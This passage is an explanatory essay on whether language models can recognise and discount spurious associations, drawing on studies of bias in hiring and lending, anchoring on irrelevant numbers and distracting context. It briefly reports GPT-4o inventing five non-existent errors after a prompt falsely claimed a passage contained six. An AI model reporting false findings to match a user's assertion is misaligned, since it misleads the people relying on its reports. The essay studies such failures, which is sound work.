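# Whether a language model can learn which of its own associations are spurious

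## What makes an association spurious, and what knowing it would involve

A language model is a computer program that developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. This skill is enough for it to answer questions, write code or screen job applications. Its answers depend on everything in the text it receives, including things that should make no difference, such as an unrelated number near the question, a sentence about something else, the opinion of the person asking, or the name at the top of a résumé. Researchers call this dependence bias, a shortcut or a spurious correlation, and they have mostly dealt with it from outside, by testing models and retraining them. A capable model might be able to do part of this work itself. It would have to recognise that an unrelated number had changed its estimate, report this, and answer as if the number had not been there.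 Whether it can do so depends partly on what makes an association spurious, which is less obvious than it seems.

### From prompt to answer

The model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer takes the vector at each position, combines it with information from earlier positions and adds the result to the vector, so the final vector is a running total. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. The model uses the last activation to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total.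 The program picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Logits are a convenient scale for measuring a nudge. Suppose a model acting as a loan officer gives "approve" a logit 1.0 higher than "reject". The difference is the logarithm of the odds, so the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and if these are the only two options, the probability of approval is 73%. A postcode that adds 0.5 to the difference raises the probability to 82%. If the difference had started at 4.0, the same 0.5 would have raised the probability only from 98.2% to 98.9%, and someone who saw only the decisions would probably not have noticed the change.

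Training comes in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal weights, written Θ, to maximise

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta),$$

which is the summed log-probability of each token $u_i$ given the *k* tokens before it. Nothing in this formula separates a good reason for expecting a word from a coincidence that happens to predict it. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

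Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of it becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the reasoning can change the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues recount early experiments in which prompting a model to work in steps raised its accuracy on a set of school maths problems from 16% to 47%. They caution that a model may already have reached its answer by some internal shortcut and then write out reasoning that played no part in producing it.

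### Influence and relevance

A cue is any feature of the input that may affect the output. Its influence is the change in the output when someone adds, removes or alters only that cue. A counterfactual test measures this influence by running the same model on two inputs that differ only in the cue and comparing the outputs.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran such tests on seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions, using an automated search to propose the cues. QwQ-32B chose to interview candidates for a software engineering job 4 percentage points more often when the résumé showed greater ability in Spanish, though the job description included no language preference.

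The 4-point shift looks like a fault for this job, but for a receptionist at a hospital where half the patients speak Spanish, it would be reasonable or even too small. The measurement is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to decide whether the shift is a fault. That depends on relevance, meaning whether the cue ought to affect the answer, given the task. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift and leave it to the user to decide which shifts are improper. In their transcripts, Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model, counted an applicant's demographic background in favour of university admission ("adds diversity value") but set the same kind of information aside as "irrelevant to financial underwriting" when it assessed loans. Someone could dispute either judgement, but the dispute would be about what universities and banks ought to consider, and further tests of the model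 would not settle it.

Measuring a cue's influence is difficult because the edit must change the cue and nothing else. A new first name can alter an applicant's apparent sex, ethnicity, age and class together. In the same study, 42% of the candidate cues failed a quality check because of confounds like this. The Spanish result may be confounded too, since a follow-up control suggested an ethnic or cultural component beyond a general preference for multilingual candidates. That component also affects whether the association counts as spurious, because language skill is relevant to some jobs, but it's hard to think of many for which a hint of ethnicity should be.

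A spurious association is a link in the model through which an irrelevant cue influences its output. Establishing one takes a measurement of the cue's influence and a judgment that the cue is irrelevant. The literature often conflates the two, or places the spuriousness in the data instead of the model. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reserves the word for patterns that accompany correct answers in the training set without determining what is correct. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) extends it to features of a text that carry no meaning, such as formatting, and describes them as correlated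 with the model's output but not causally related to it. That description can't be right as it stands, because if changing the format changes the answer, the format is a cause of the answer. The format is irrelevant because it has no bearing on which answer is correct.

### Why the data cannot say which feature is spurious

Take a lender with 100 old loan files.

| Files | Income | Postcode | Outcome |
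|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | high | north | repaid |
| 50 | low | south | defaulted |

"Lend to high earners" and "lend to northerners" both fit all 100 files, because every high earner in them lives in the north and every low earner lives in the south. Holding back 20 files as a test set doesn't help, because both rules get those right too, and ten million more files with the same pattern wouldn't help either. Suppose a model scores applicants by $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is +1 for high earners and −1 for low earners, and $x_2$ is +1 for the north and −1 for the south. In every file $x_1 = x_2$, so the score is $(w_1 + w_2)x_1$ and training can determine only the sum of the weights. The weight pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) therefore fit equally well. They give a high earner in the south scores of +2, −2 and 0 respectively, but no such person is in the files.

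The lender needs information from outside the files to tell whether income or postcode is the spurious predictor. One source is an intervention, in which the lender pays for some randomly chosen southerners on low incomes to move north and checks whether they repay any better. Another is data from a second city where the original pattern doesn't hold, because a city that repeated it couldn't distinguish the two rules. Suppose 10 of the 50 high earners there live in the south and 10 of the 50 low earners live in the north. If income still predicts every outcome, the income rule scores 100 out of 100 and the postcode rule scores 80. The lender could also use background knowledge that people repay loans out of income and that an address provides no money.

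A counterfactual test on the trained model differs from all of these. Editing the postcode in a file and running the model again shows how much weight the model gives the postcode, but not how much it should give it. Relevance also depends on more than predictive power. Suppose northern employers really are steadier, so that postcode does add some predictive power. The lender may still be obliged to ignore it because it stands in for ethnicity, and adding data from any number of cities would not reveal that obligation.

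Researchers studied this problem in image classifiers well before they worried about it in chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases under the name shortcut learning. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, moons are always in the other two corners, and stars are larger. Shape, number of white pixels and position are therefore each enough to classify every training picture. The network relied on position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and category. In a real case, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. *What Do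 Large Language Models Know?* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, using the example of a vision system that identified horses by a watermark found on every horse picture in its training set.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "data cannot replace making assumptions". Some of these assumptions are built into the network's design. A convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, could not have used the position shortcut, but that is an advantage only if someone has already decided that shape should count.

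Arjovsky and colleagues tried to get the missing information from additional environments. In their thought experiment, cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly stand on sand, so a classifier learns to tell them apart by the landscape. If 80% of the cows are on green pasture in one collection of pictures and 90% in another, the difference shows that landscape is an unstable predictor. The usual practice of pooling and shuffling the data hides this difference. Their method, invariant risk minimization, keeps the collections separate and looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

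One of their examples shows this instability numerically. $Y$ equals a cause $X_1$ plus noise of variance σ², and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is about 0.91 in an environment where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. Ordinary training uses $X_2$ because it improves the fit in both environments, but the invariance requirement excludes it because its best coefficient differs between them. $X_2$ is nonetheless correlated with $Y$ for a real reason, since it is an effect of $Y$. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) avoids the word "spurious" for this reason and calls such features environmental.

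Their analysis found that, in the linear case, the method is sure to find the right features only if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. With fewer, a predictor that uses only environmental features can do better on the training data than one that uses the right features. In the non-linear case, a predictor can look almost identical to the right one in training and then get nearly everything wrong wherever the correlation reverses. Such a technique is hard to apply to text, which has very many features that might vary and is seldom sorted into labelled environments.

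### Whether reading about the world helps

That leaves outside knowledge, and here a language model differs from a classifier trained on 100 loan files. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues, however, that a model trained to predict tokens learns which outputs go with which inputs, $P(Y \mid X)$, and never what would happen under an intervention, $P(Y \mid do(X))$. On this view, the model has no access to information about which associations in its training text are causal and which are spurious.

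The argument is sound for the loan files but much weaker for a library of text. Economics textbooks, reports of randomised trials and court rulings on discriminatory lending record other people's interventions and judgments of relevance. A model can learn these by predicting words, as it learns other facts. Grok's remark about underwriting is one such judgment, which the 100 files could never have yielded. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* favours training models with a reward *r* that satisfies $r(x, y) = r(x', y)$ whenever the inputs $x$ and $x'$ differ only in spurious features. This remedy requires somebody to list the spurious features first, and a model trained on such texts is a plausible candidate.

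However, having the knowledge does not stop the association from forming. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied links between subject areas and sentence patterns, meaning sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning. In a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, open models already pretrained on trillions of tokens, on 21,606 facts. Each kind of fact (country, genre, birthplace and so on) had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94% of the facts correctly in the pattern it had learned for them and 40% in a pattern from another subject.

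The drop is less damning than it first appears. To avoid giving hints, the researchers worded all the patterns neutrally, along the lines of "X has an association with Y". The pattern was then almost the only sign of which relation the prompt was about, and a human reader would have relied on it too. The more damning result is that when they swapped key words for their opposites, so that the sentence no longer expressed the fact, the 13-billion-parameter model still produced the original answer 93% of the time in the familiar pattern. With random words in the same pattern, it did so only 13% of the time, so the Paris example is not typical of the controlled experiment.

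Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned themselves. They had GPT-4o classify the sentiment of tweets after replacing words with synonyms, and it scored 69% on familiar patterns and 36% on unfamiliar ones. They call this result speculative because they can't confirm that GPT-4o trained on this data. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, so the model was likely to do worse on close rewordings of the unfamiliar patterns whatever the reason. The study shows that fine-tuning can create a link between grammar and content strong enough to override the meaning of a sentence, in models of every size tested. It provides little evidence of how common such links are in the models people use, and it did not cover models that reason before answering.

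### Four abilities

Literate adults know that grammar doesn't indicate where Paris is, and a model asked about this in general terms might well agree. The association could still affect its answers as before. "Knowing that an association is spurious" covers at least four abilities, and a model could have some of them without the others.

A model might judge the cue irrelevant, which it can do from knowledge of lending or geography, without any information about itself. It might recognise that the cue influenced this particular answer, which is a fact about its own computation that a counterfactual test can check. It might also report that influence. Researchers count an influence as verbalized when the model cites the cue as a reason for its decision, not when it merely repeats the applicant's postcode. Finally, it might discount the cue by returning to the blinded answer, the one it gives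 when the cue is absent from its input.

To discount an association, a model has to correct for it by the right amount. If the postcode added 0.5 to the logit difference, the model has to subtract 0.5. Subtracting 1.5 would leave northern applicants worse off than if the model had never seen their address. People are poor at this kind of subtraction. In hindsight bias, for example, knowing the outcome distorts their memory of what they expected beforehand. Models have shown a related weakness in carrying out what they can describe. Van Duijn and colleagues report, from studies of 2024 and 2025, that language models could write a correct algorithm for a problem and then fail to follow it step by step.

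A model can also give the right answer or disclosure without judging an association spurious or recognising its influence. If the postcode is deleted before the model sees the file, the model gives a perfect blinded answer without having judged or recognised anything. A model can also say that an applicant's name may have swayed it only because it has read that names sway models, and it may be right by luck. A sensible disclaimer doesn't show that the rest of a decision is sound either. In the lending task where Grok dismissed demographic information as irrelevant, Arcuschin and colleagues found that it approved applicants 2.1 percentage points more often when the file presented them as women, mostly without citing gender as a reason.

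Psychologists found much the same gaps in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its effect when the interviewer raised it. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this doubled the frequency of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave explanations like "My mother uses Tide".

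People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who had read it thought it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted nearly the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people explain their responses from general theories about what plausibly causes what. Such an explanation can be correct if the true cause is a plausible one, even when the person didn't reach it through introspection.

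The scope of that conclusion is disputed. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about which stimuli would matter were no more accurate than their subjects' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study rest on a mistaken view of what we should expect introspection to reveal.

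The test in the Updike study can nonetheless be applied to language models. If a model's account of its own influences is no more accurate than the guess of an outsider with the same behavioural evidence, the account is no evidence of privileged access, meaning information about the model's own states that the model can use and the outsider can't. Experimenters can also check a model's account of a single answer, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with their shoppers, by running the model again on the same input with only the cue changed, as many times as the randomness of its sampling requires. No shopper could choose again with the stockings rearranged and no memory of the first choice, so the position effect was established only for the group, and any one person's denial might have been true.

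## Anchoring: how an arbitrary number pulls an estimate

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift towards a number that came just before it, even when the number is irrelevant to the question. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1974 with a roulette wheel, which stopped at 10 for some participants and at 65 for others. The participants then estimated what percentage of United Nations countries are African. As Valencia-Clavijo (2025) recounts in *Anchors in the Machine*, the median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

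Few cues are so plainly irrelevant, or so easy to swap. An experimenter can replace 10 with 65 and leave every other word alone, which avoids most of the confounds that come with changing an applicant's name. The usual measure of the influence is the anchoring index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{estimate after high anchor} - \text{estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

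For the roulette wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did, and a negative index means the estimates moved in the opposite direction. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual human range as 0.4 to 0.6.

Experimenters can also ask a model the same question with no anchor, which gives the blinded answer. Suppose a model answers 30% with no anchor, 28% after an anchor of 10 and 50% after an anchor of 65. The index is 0.4, but nearly all of it comes from the high anchor. To correct for the anchors, the model would have to subtract 20 points after the high one and add 2 after the low one.

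### How far models follow the number

Huang and colleagues wrote 100 questions that they expected models not to have memorised. Sixty ask the model to compare a quantity with a given number and then to estimate the quantity. One asks whether the world's avocado farms use more or less than 10.85 billion cubic metres of water a year (3.65 billion in the low version), then asks for the actual figure, which is 6.9 billion. The other forty begin with an unrelated sentence containing a number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. They ran each version 100 times. They counted a comparison question as anchored if the high and low answers differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4. They counted an unrelated-number question as anchored if the answers changed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

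Across eleven models, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, which reasons before answering, to about 60% for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The unrelated sentences had much less effect on the large models, anchoring 13% of questions for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3-235B. Both measures ignore direction, so a question could count as anchored even if the model's estimate moved away from the number.

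The anchors in the comparison questions also pose a problem because they are relevant to the answer. They lie between half and twice the true value, so asking whether a quantity is above 10.85 billion gives a fair hint about its size. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated the effect of the hint from that of the number itself by describing the same figure either as the output of a random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. With the random label, the index (computed on logarithms) was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It was 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which came close to repeating the random number.

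The stronger models' figures may be low because the models already know the answers, so they don't show that the models have learned to set random numbers aside. Jhang's preliminary screening found that GPT-6.1 Sol already knew too many of the answers for a confirmatory test. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median index of 0 for gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions and of 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. Telling the model which psychological effect was under test didn't lower the index for invented quantities. But a model has nothing else to go on when the quantity is invented, so using the anchor may be reasonable, and the model has no well-founded blinded answer to return to.

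Confidence seems to protect a model from anchoring more than accuracy does. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) describe earlier work by two of them in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. Part of the reason may be that, as with the loan officer, the same nudge has less visible effect when a model is already nearly certain. The spurious association could then go unnoticed until someone asked the model about a topic it knew less well.

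Sometimes the user asserts the number. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, told six models that a passage contained "exactly" some number of language errors, which was either two too high or two too low. The four GPT and Claude models moved their reported counts by 82% to 94% of the gap between the two figures, and the two Gemini models by about 5% or less. GPT-4o, told that a passage with four errors had six, reported one real error and made up five. Yang points out that the shift could be anchoring, imitation or obedience to the prompt. The Gemini models weren't clearly better proofreaders, since they reported too few errors whatever the prompt said.

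### Dividing the credit among parts of the prompt

An index measures how far an answer moved, but not how much each part of the prompt contributed. Valencia-Clavijo tried to measure those contributions in six small open models, the largest of which was Llama-2-7B. He computed the log-probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%", rather than sampling answers, and averaged the answers weighted by their probabilities. The typical shift between anchors of 10 and 65 was 7.2 percentage points, equivalent to an index of 0.13.

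He then split each prompt into four fields: the opening scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the number itself. To credit the number with its share of the result, he used the Banzhaf value, a measure from the theory of voting. It gives the average difference that one member makes across all the coalitions the other members could form. Here the other three fields can be present or absent in eight combinations *S*, so the number's value for an answer *y* is

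$$\beta(y) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S}\left[\log P(y \mid S \text{ with the number}) - \log P(y \mid S)\right].$$

If adding "65" raised the log-probability of "60%" by 1.2 in four combinations and by 0.4 in the other four, the value would be 0.8, so the number would multiply the probability of that answer by about 2.2. With only four fields, the calculation takes 16 prompts and can be exact. The better-known Shapley value instead weights combinations by their size.

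The Banzhaf results often did not match the behaviour. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after the high anchor, yet the number's average Banzhaf value was usually lower after that anchor. The two can differ because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the values over all 101 answers. A number that made every percentage twice as likely would raise that average without changing the estimate, which depends only on how likely the answers are relative to one another. The values for individual answers are therefore better evidence of anchoring than their average. Some of the 16 prompts are also fragments that no user would write, such as a number with no question.

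### Tracing the pull inside the model

Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model normally, ran it again with noise added to the important words, and then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought back the original output. Restoring activations at the anchor's position helped only in the layers before the middle, so they concluded that anchoring is shallow. The conclusion is weak because it rests on ten questions and one model. Information from a word also moves to later positions in later layers, so restoring almost any word's activations at its own position would help most in early layers.

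Owusu and colleagues traced the effect in more detail in four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. Each question followed a sentence about a slot machine that contained either an anchor or a string of X's of the same length in tokens. Their measure of the pull was

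$$m = \text{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \text{logit}(\text{anchor option}),$$

which falls as the anchor gains on the correct answer. It fell in all four models, by between 0.12 on average (Llama base, low anchor) and 7.10 (instruction-tuned Qwen, high anchor). A fall of 7.10 multiplies the odds of the anchor against the correct answer by about 1,200. The average estimate in that case moved by only a fifth of the range of options, which is possible because the odds can change enormously while the anchor option remains unlikely.

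To find which parts of the network carry this change, one could patch every component in turn, but that takes a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

1. Run the model on the prompt with X's and on the prompt with the anchor, and record the activations in both.
2. Compute the gradient of *m*, which gives the rate at which *m* would change if each activation changed slightly.
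3. Multiply each activation's change between the two runs by its gradient. If an activation rises by 2 units and *m* falls by 0.3 per unit, its estimated effect is −0.6.
4. Rank the components, or the connections between them, by the size of their estimated effects and keep the highest-ranked as a candidate circuit.
5. Test the circuit by running the prompt with X's, keeping the activations in the circuit and overwriting all the others with those from the anchored run. If the circuit carries the effect, *m* should stay close to its unanchored value.

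Step 3 introduces error by treating the nonlinear network as linear. The best version of the method reduces this error by averaging gradients taken at several points between the two inputs. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, connections chosen this way preserved 92% to 97% of the gap in *m*, while whole components preserved 36% to 71%. Connections did better partly because they are finer units, but the result still suggests that switching off a few biased components can't remove anchoring.

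The important connections were in the early layers of the Llama models and the middle to late layers of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues had traced a Llama model, so the early-layer effect they found may be specific to that family. Within a model, the top 5% of connections for high and low anchors overlapped by about two thirds, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. Circuits carried over less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In one case, a small circuit preserved 92% of the gap, but only 29% when the connections were ranked using the tuned version. Anyone editing activations to reduce anchoring may therefore have to find the connections again after each round of training. The experiment compared irrelevant numbers only with X's, so it doesn't show whether the same connections also carry numbers the model should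 use. If they do, cutting them would also impair its use of relevant information.

### Whether reasoning loosens the anchor

Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of anchored questions after each.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask for careful thought | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Add a background fact | 50.5% | 40.0% |
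| Ask for a second, better answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tune on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Ask for independent criteria, then an answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Background facts may have done harm because they can introduce other numbers, such as the paper's example that the UK has about 27.8 million households. The figures for fine-tuning understate its effect because they include the original results for the questions used in training. The last remedy has the model reason briefly about how it would judge the matter without a reference value. This gave the largest improvement for Llama. For Qwen, it reduced anchoring on the comparison questions but increased anchoring on the unrelated numbers from 35% to 50%.

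Huang and colleagues concluded that reasoning is the best way to reduce anchoring, based on the Llama result and the low scores of the two reasoning models in their comparison. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found less anchoring in reasoning models, in simulated price negotiations. By Jhang's account, however, the stronger GPT models in Lou's *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) stayed anchored even when prompted to reason step by step or to ignore the hint. One template from that study includes a warning that hints "may or may not be relevant", but it also scripts an opening in which the model says it is answering "based on the provided information", which does little to encourage it to ignore the hints.

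*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) is the most direct challenge. It compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from four model families on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. The reasoning version was not less biased in any family. Its bias was 0.031 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157).

Differences between the models explain part of the conflict. Huang and colleagues did not compare matched pairs, and most of their non-reasoning models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size. GPT-4o, a large model that does not reason before answering, was anchored on 27% of the questions, compared with 25% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and it did slightly better than R1 on the unrelated numbers. Kraishan's pairs are a fairer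 test of reasoning, especially the Claude and GPT pairs, which compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

The measures matter at least as much. Kraishan's main comparison pools all six biases and counts movement in either direction, and only five of the 30 scenarios concern anchoring. On those five, the smallest average effect (0.11) belonged to a reasoning model, Qwen3-thinking, and the largest (0.20) to Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. These models come from different families, so the difference can't show that reasoning helps, but it fits the earlier finding better than the pooled result does. The scores also divide the shift by the length of the answer scale, whereas an anchoring index divides it by the gap between anchors. The average of 0.16 therefore means about one step on a seven-point scale and can't be compared with the human index of 0.4 to 0.6.

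The tasks differ too. A model can use acreage and rainfall to estimate an answer about avocado farming, but a management scenario may give it little basis for an independent estimate. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much such choices can matter. Vaccaro measured anchoring under 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question, anchor distance, way of presenting the anchor and treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing the combination.

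Kraishan also tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias, and found no reliable decline in any model. The requested budgets went up to 8,192 tokens, but the actual reasoning lengths covered a narrower range. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 tokens on average at the highest setting, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a few hundred extra tokens will remove an anchor's effect. They don't cover the much longer reasoning that models can do on hard problems.

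Kraishan's instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering did slightly better, reducing anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and was not significant (p = .057). A two-sided test using only the direction of change could not have reached significance either, because all five scenarios would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Two of the seven models did not improve. The comparison prompt without an anchor did not include the instruction, so the reduction might also come from making the model write something before it answers.

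Huang and colleagues had found a seemingly opposite pattern in DeepSeek-R1, where the anchor appeared less often in the model's reasoning on questions where it had little effect. Both findings can be true, since the anchor may appear mainly when the model has little else to go on, which is different from the model being instructed to repeat it. If restating the numbers also helps in more scenarios, the instruction will have a practical advantage over most warnings about bias, because it covers every number in the prompt and nobody has to know beforehand which one is irrelevant.

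## Irrelevant context and the wording of the prompt

An anchor is a single number that an experimenter can delete. The irrelevant material in ordinary prompts is longer, because users add incidental details and software inserts retrieved documents and old conversations. The wording and layout of any prompt can also influence the answer, even when all of the content is relevant.

### Distracting sentences

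Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks what Maria spends on soap in a year if an eight-dollar bar lasts her two months, and the added sentence mentions what her neighbour buys every ten months. OpenAI's Codex, prompted to reason in steps, solved 95% of the original problems and 72% of the altered ones. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63%) than when it was about something else (81%). When the researchers sampled 20 solutions to each altered problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time, so Codex could nearly always solve the problem with the distractor present but did not do so reliably.

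*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on arithmetic problems with added clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted these five and answered 185 instead of 190. Every model did worse with such additions, in the worst case by more than 65%. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause, only some of the models improved.

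Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically. The results also fit a milder interpretation. People who write school problems seldom include irrelevant details, so a model has some reason to look for a purpose in each detail, and a pupil might do the same. Subtracting the small kiwis is still wrong, because they count toward the total.

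Handwritten distractors differ from one another in many ways at once. For finer control, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called GSM-DC, described in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* Each problem starts as a graph whose points are quantities and whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. A program picks the chain of quantities that leads to the answer, adds others that can't affect it, and turns them all into sentences about things such as the number of supermarkets on a campus. Software can then check every line of the model's working.

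On problems with five reasoning steps, the share of solutions in which Grok-3 got every line right fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy was less affected and stayed relatively high. Yang and colleagues also report that the error rate grows roughly as $m^{\delta}$ for *m* distractors, with δ for Grok-3 rising from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. With an exponent of 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but Grok-3's rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. The claim that errors increase much more steeply with distractors on problems with more steps therefore needs a better fit to support it.

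They also trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on such problems. After training without distractors, it solved 82% of clean problems and 36% of distracting ones. After training with many distractors, it still solved 82% of clean problems and solved 78% of distracting ones. However, it solved only 19% of distracting problems that were longer than any in its training.

Newer models have nearly solved some tests of this kind but still do badly on others. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests models on a four-step deduction hidden among up to 128 irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% accuracy with 64. *DERELAB* (2026) gives models a series of updates to a problem. Irrelevant updates wrongly changed GPT-5.1's answer 0.9% of the time, compared with 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1's confidence was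 less steady than its answers, since relevant updates moved it only 1.29 times as much as irrelevant ones.

The results are worse when the model has to search documents or rely on knowledge it is unsure of. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports a 38% drop for Gemini-2.5-Pro with distractors in its context, and finds that access to tools made models more vulnerable because they kept retrieving irrelevant text. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), GPT-5 lost half of its correct answers in one group of questions once irrelevant context was added. Some of that loss may be chance, since the paper includes questions about the year a company was founded, and a model that is guessing a year can be right the first time and wrong the second. Even so, the pattern resembles anchoring, where models' answers were also easiest to change on questions they were unsure about.

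### The intrusion pathway

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to trace how an irrelevant sentence worsens predictions inside five open base models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Adding "Germany's capital city is Berlin" before it raises the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8, while adding "Computers are useful" lowers it by 1.1. A tendency to repeat "Computers" would not by itself explain this drop, because it could raise the logit of "Computers" without lowering that of "Berlin".

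Their explanation depends on attention heads, the parts of a layer that combine information from different positions. Each head takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. The proposed pathway has four parts:

1. Components called MLPs, which work on one position at a time, add associated information at "Germany". They do the same at "Computers". The irrelevant sentence leaves the information at "Germany" essentially intact.
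2. Some heads copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, which the model uses to predict the next token.
3. Heads in the middle layers that pick out answers of the right type, such as cities, give the irrelevant text only about 1% of their attention. They give 19% to 27% to the answer when the context states it.
4. A small group of heads, mostly in late layers, does attend to the irrelevant sentence. These "intrusion heads" add distractor-related content at the last position, and the support for "Berlin" that they draw from the question gets weaker.

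To find the intrusion heads, Kukreja and colleagues scored every head by averaging

$$a \times \max(0,\; d_{\text{bare}} - d_{\text{distracted}})$$

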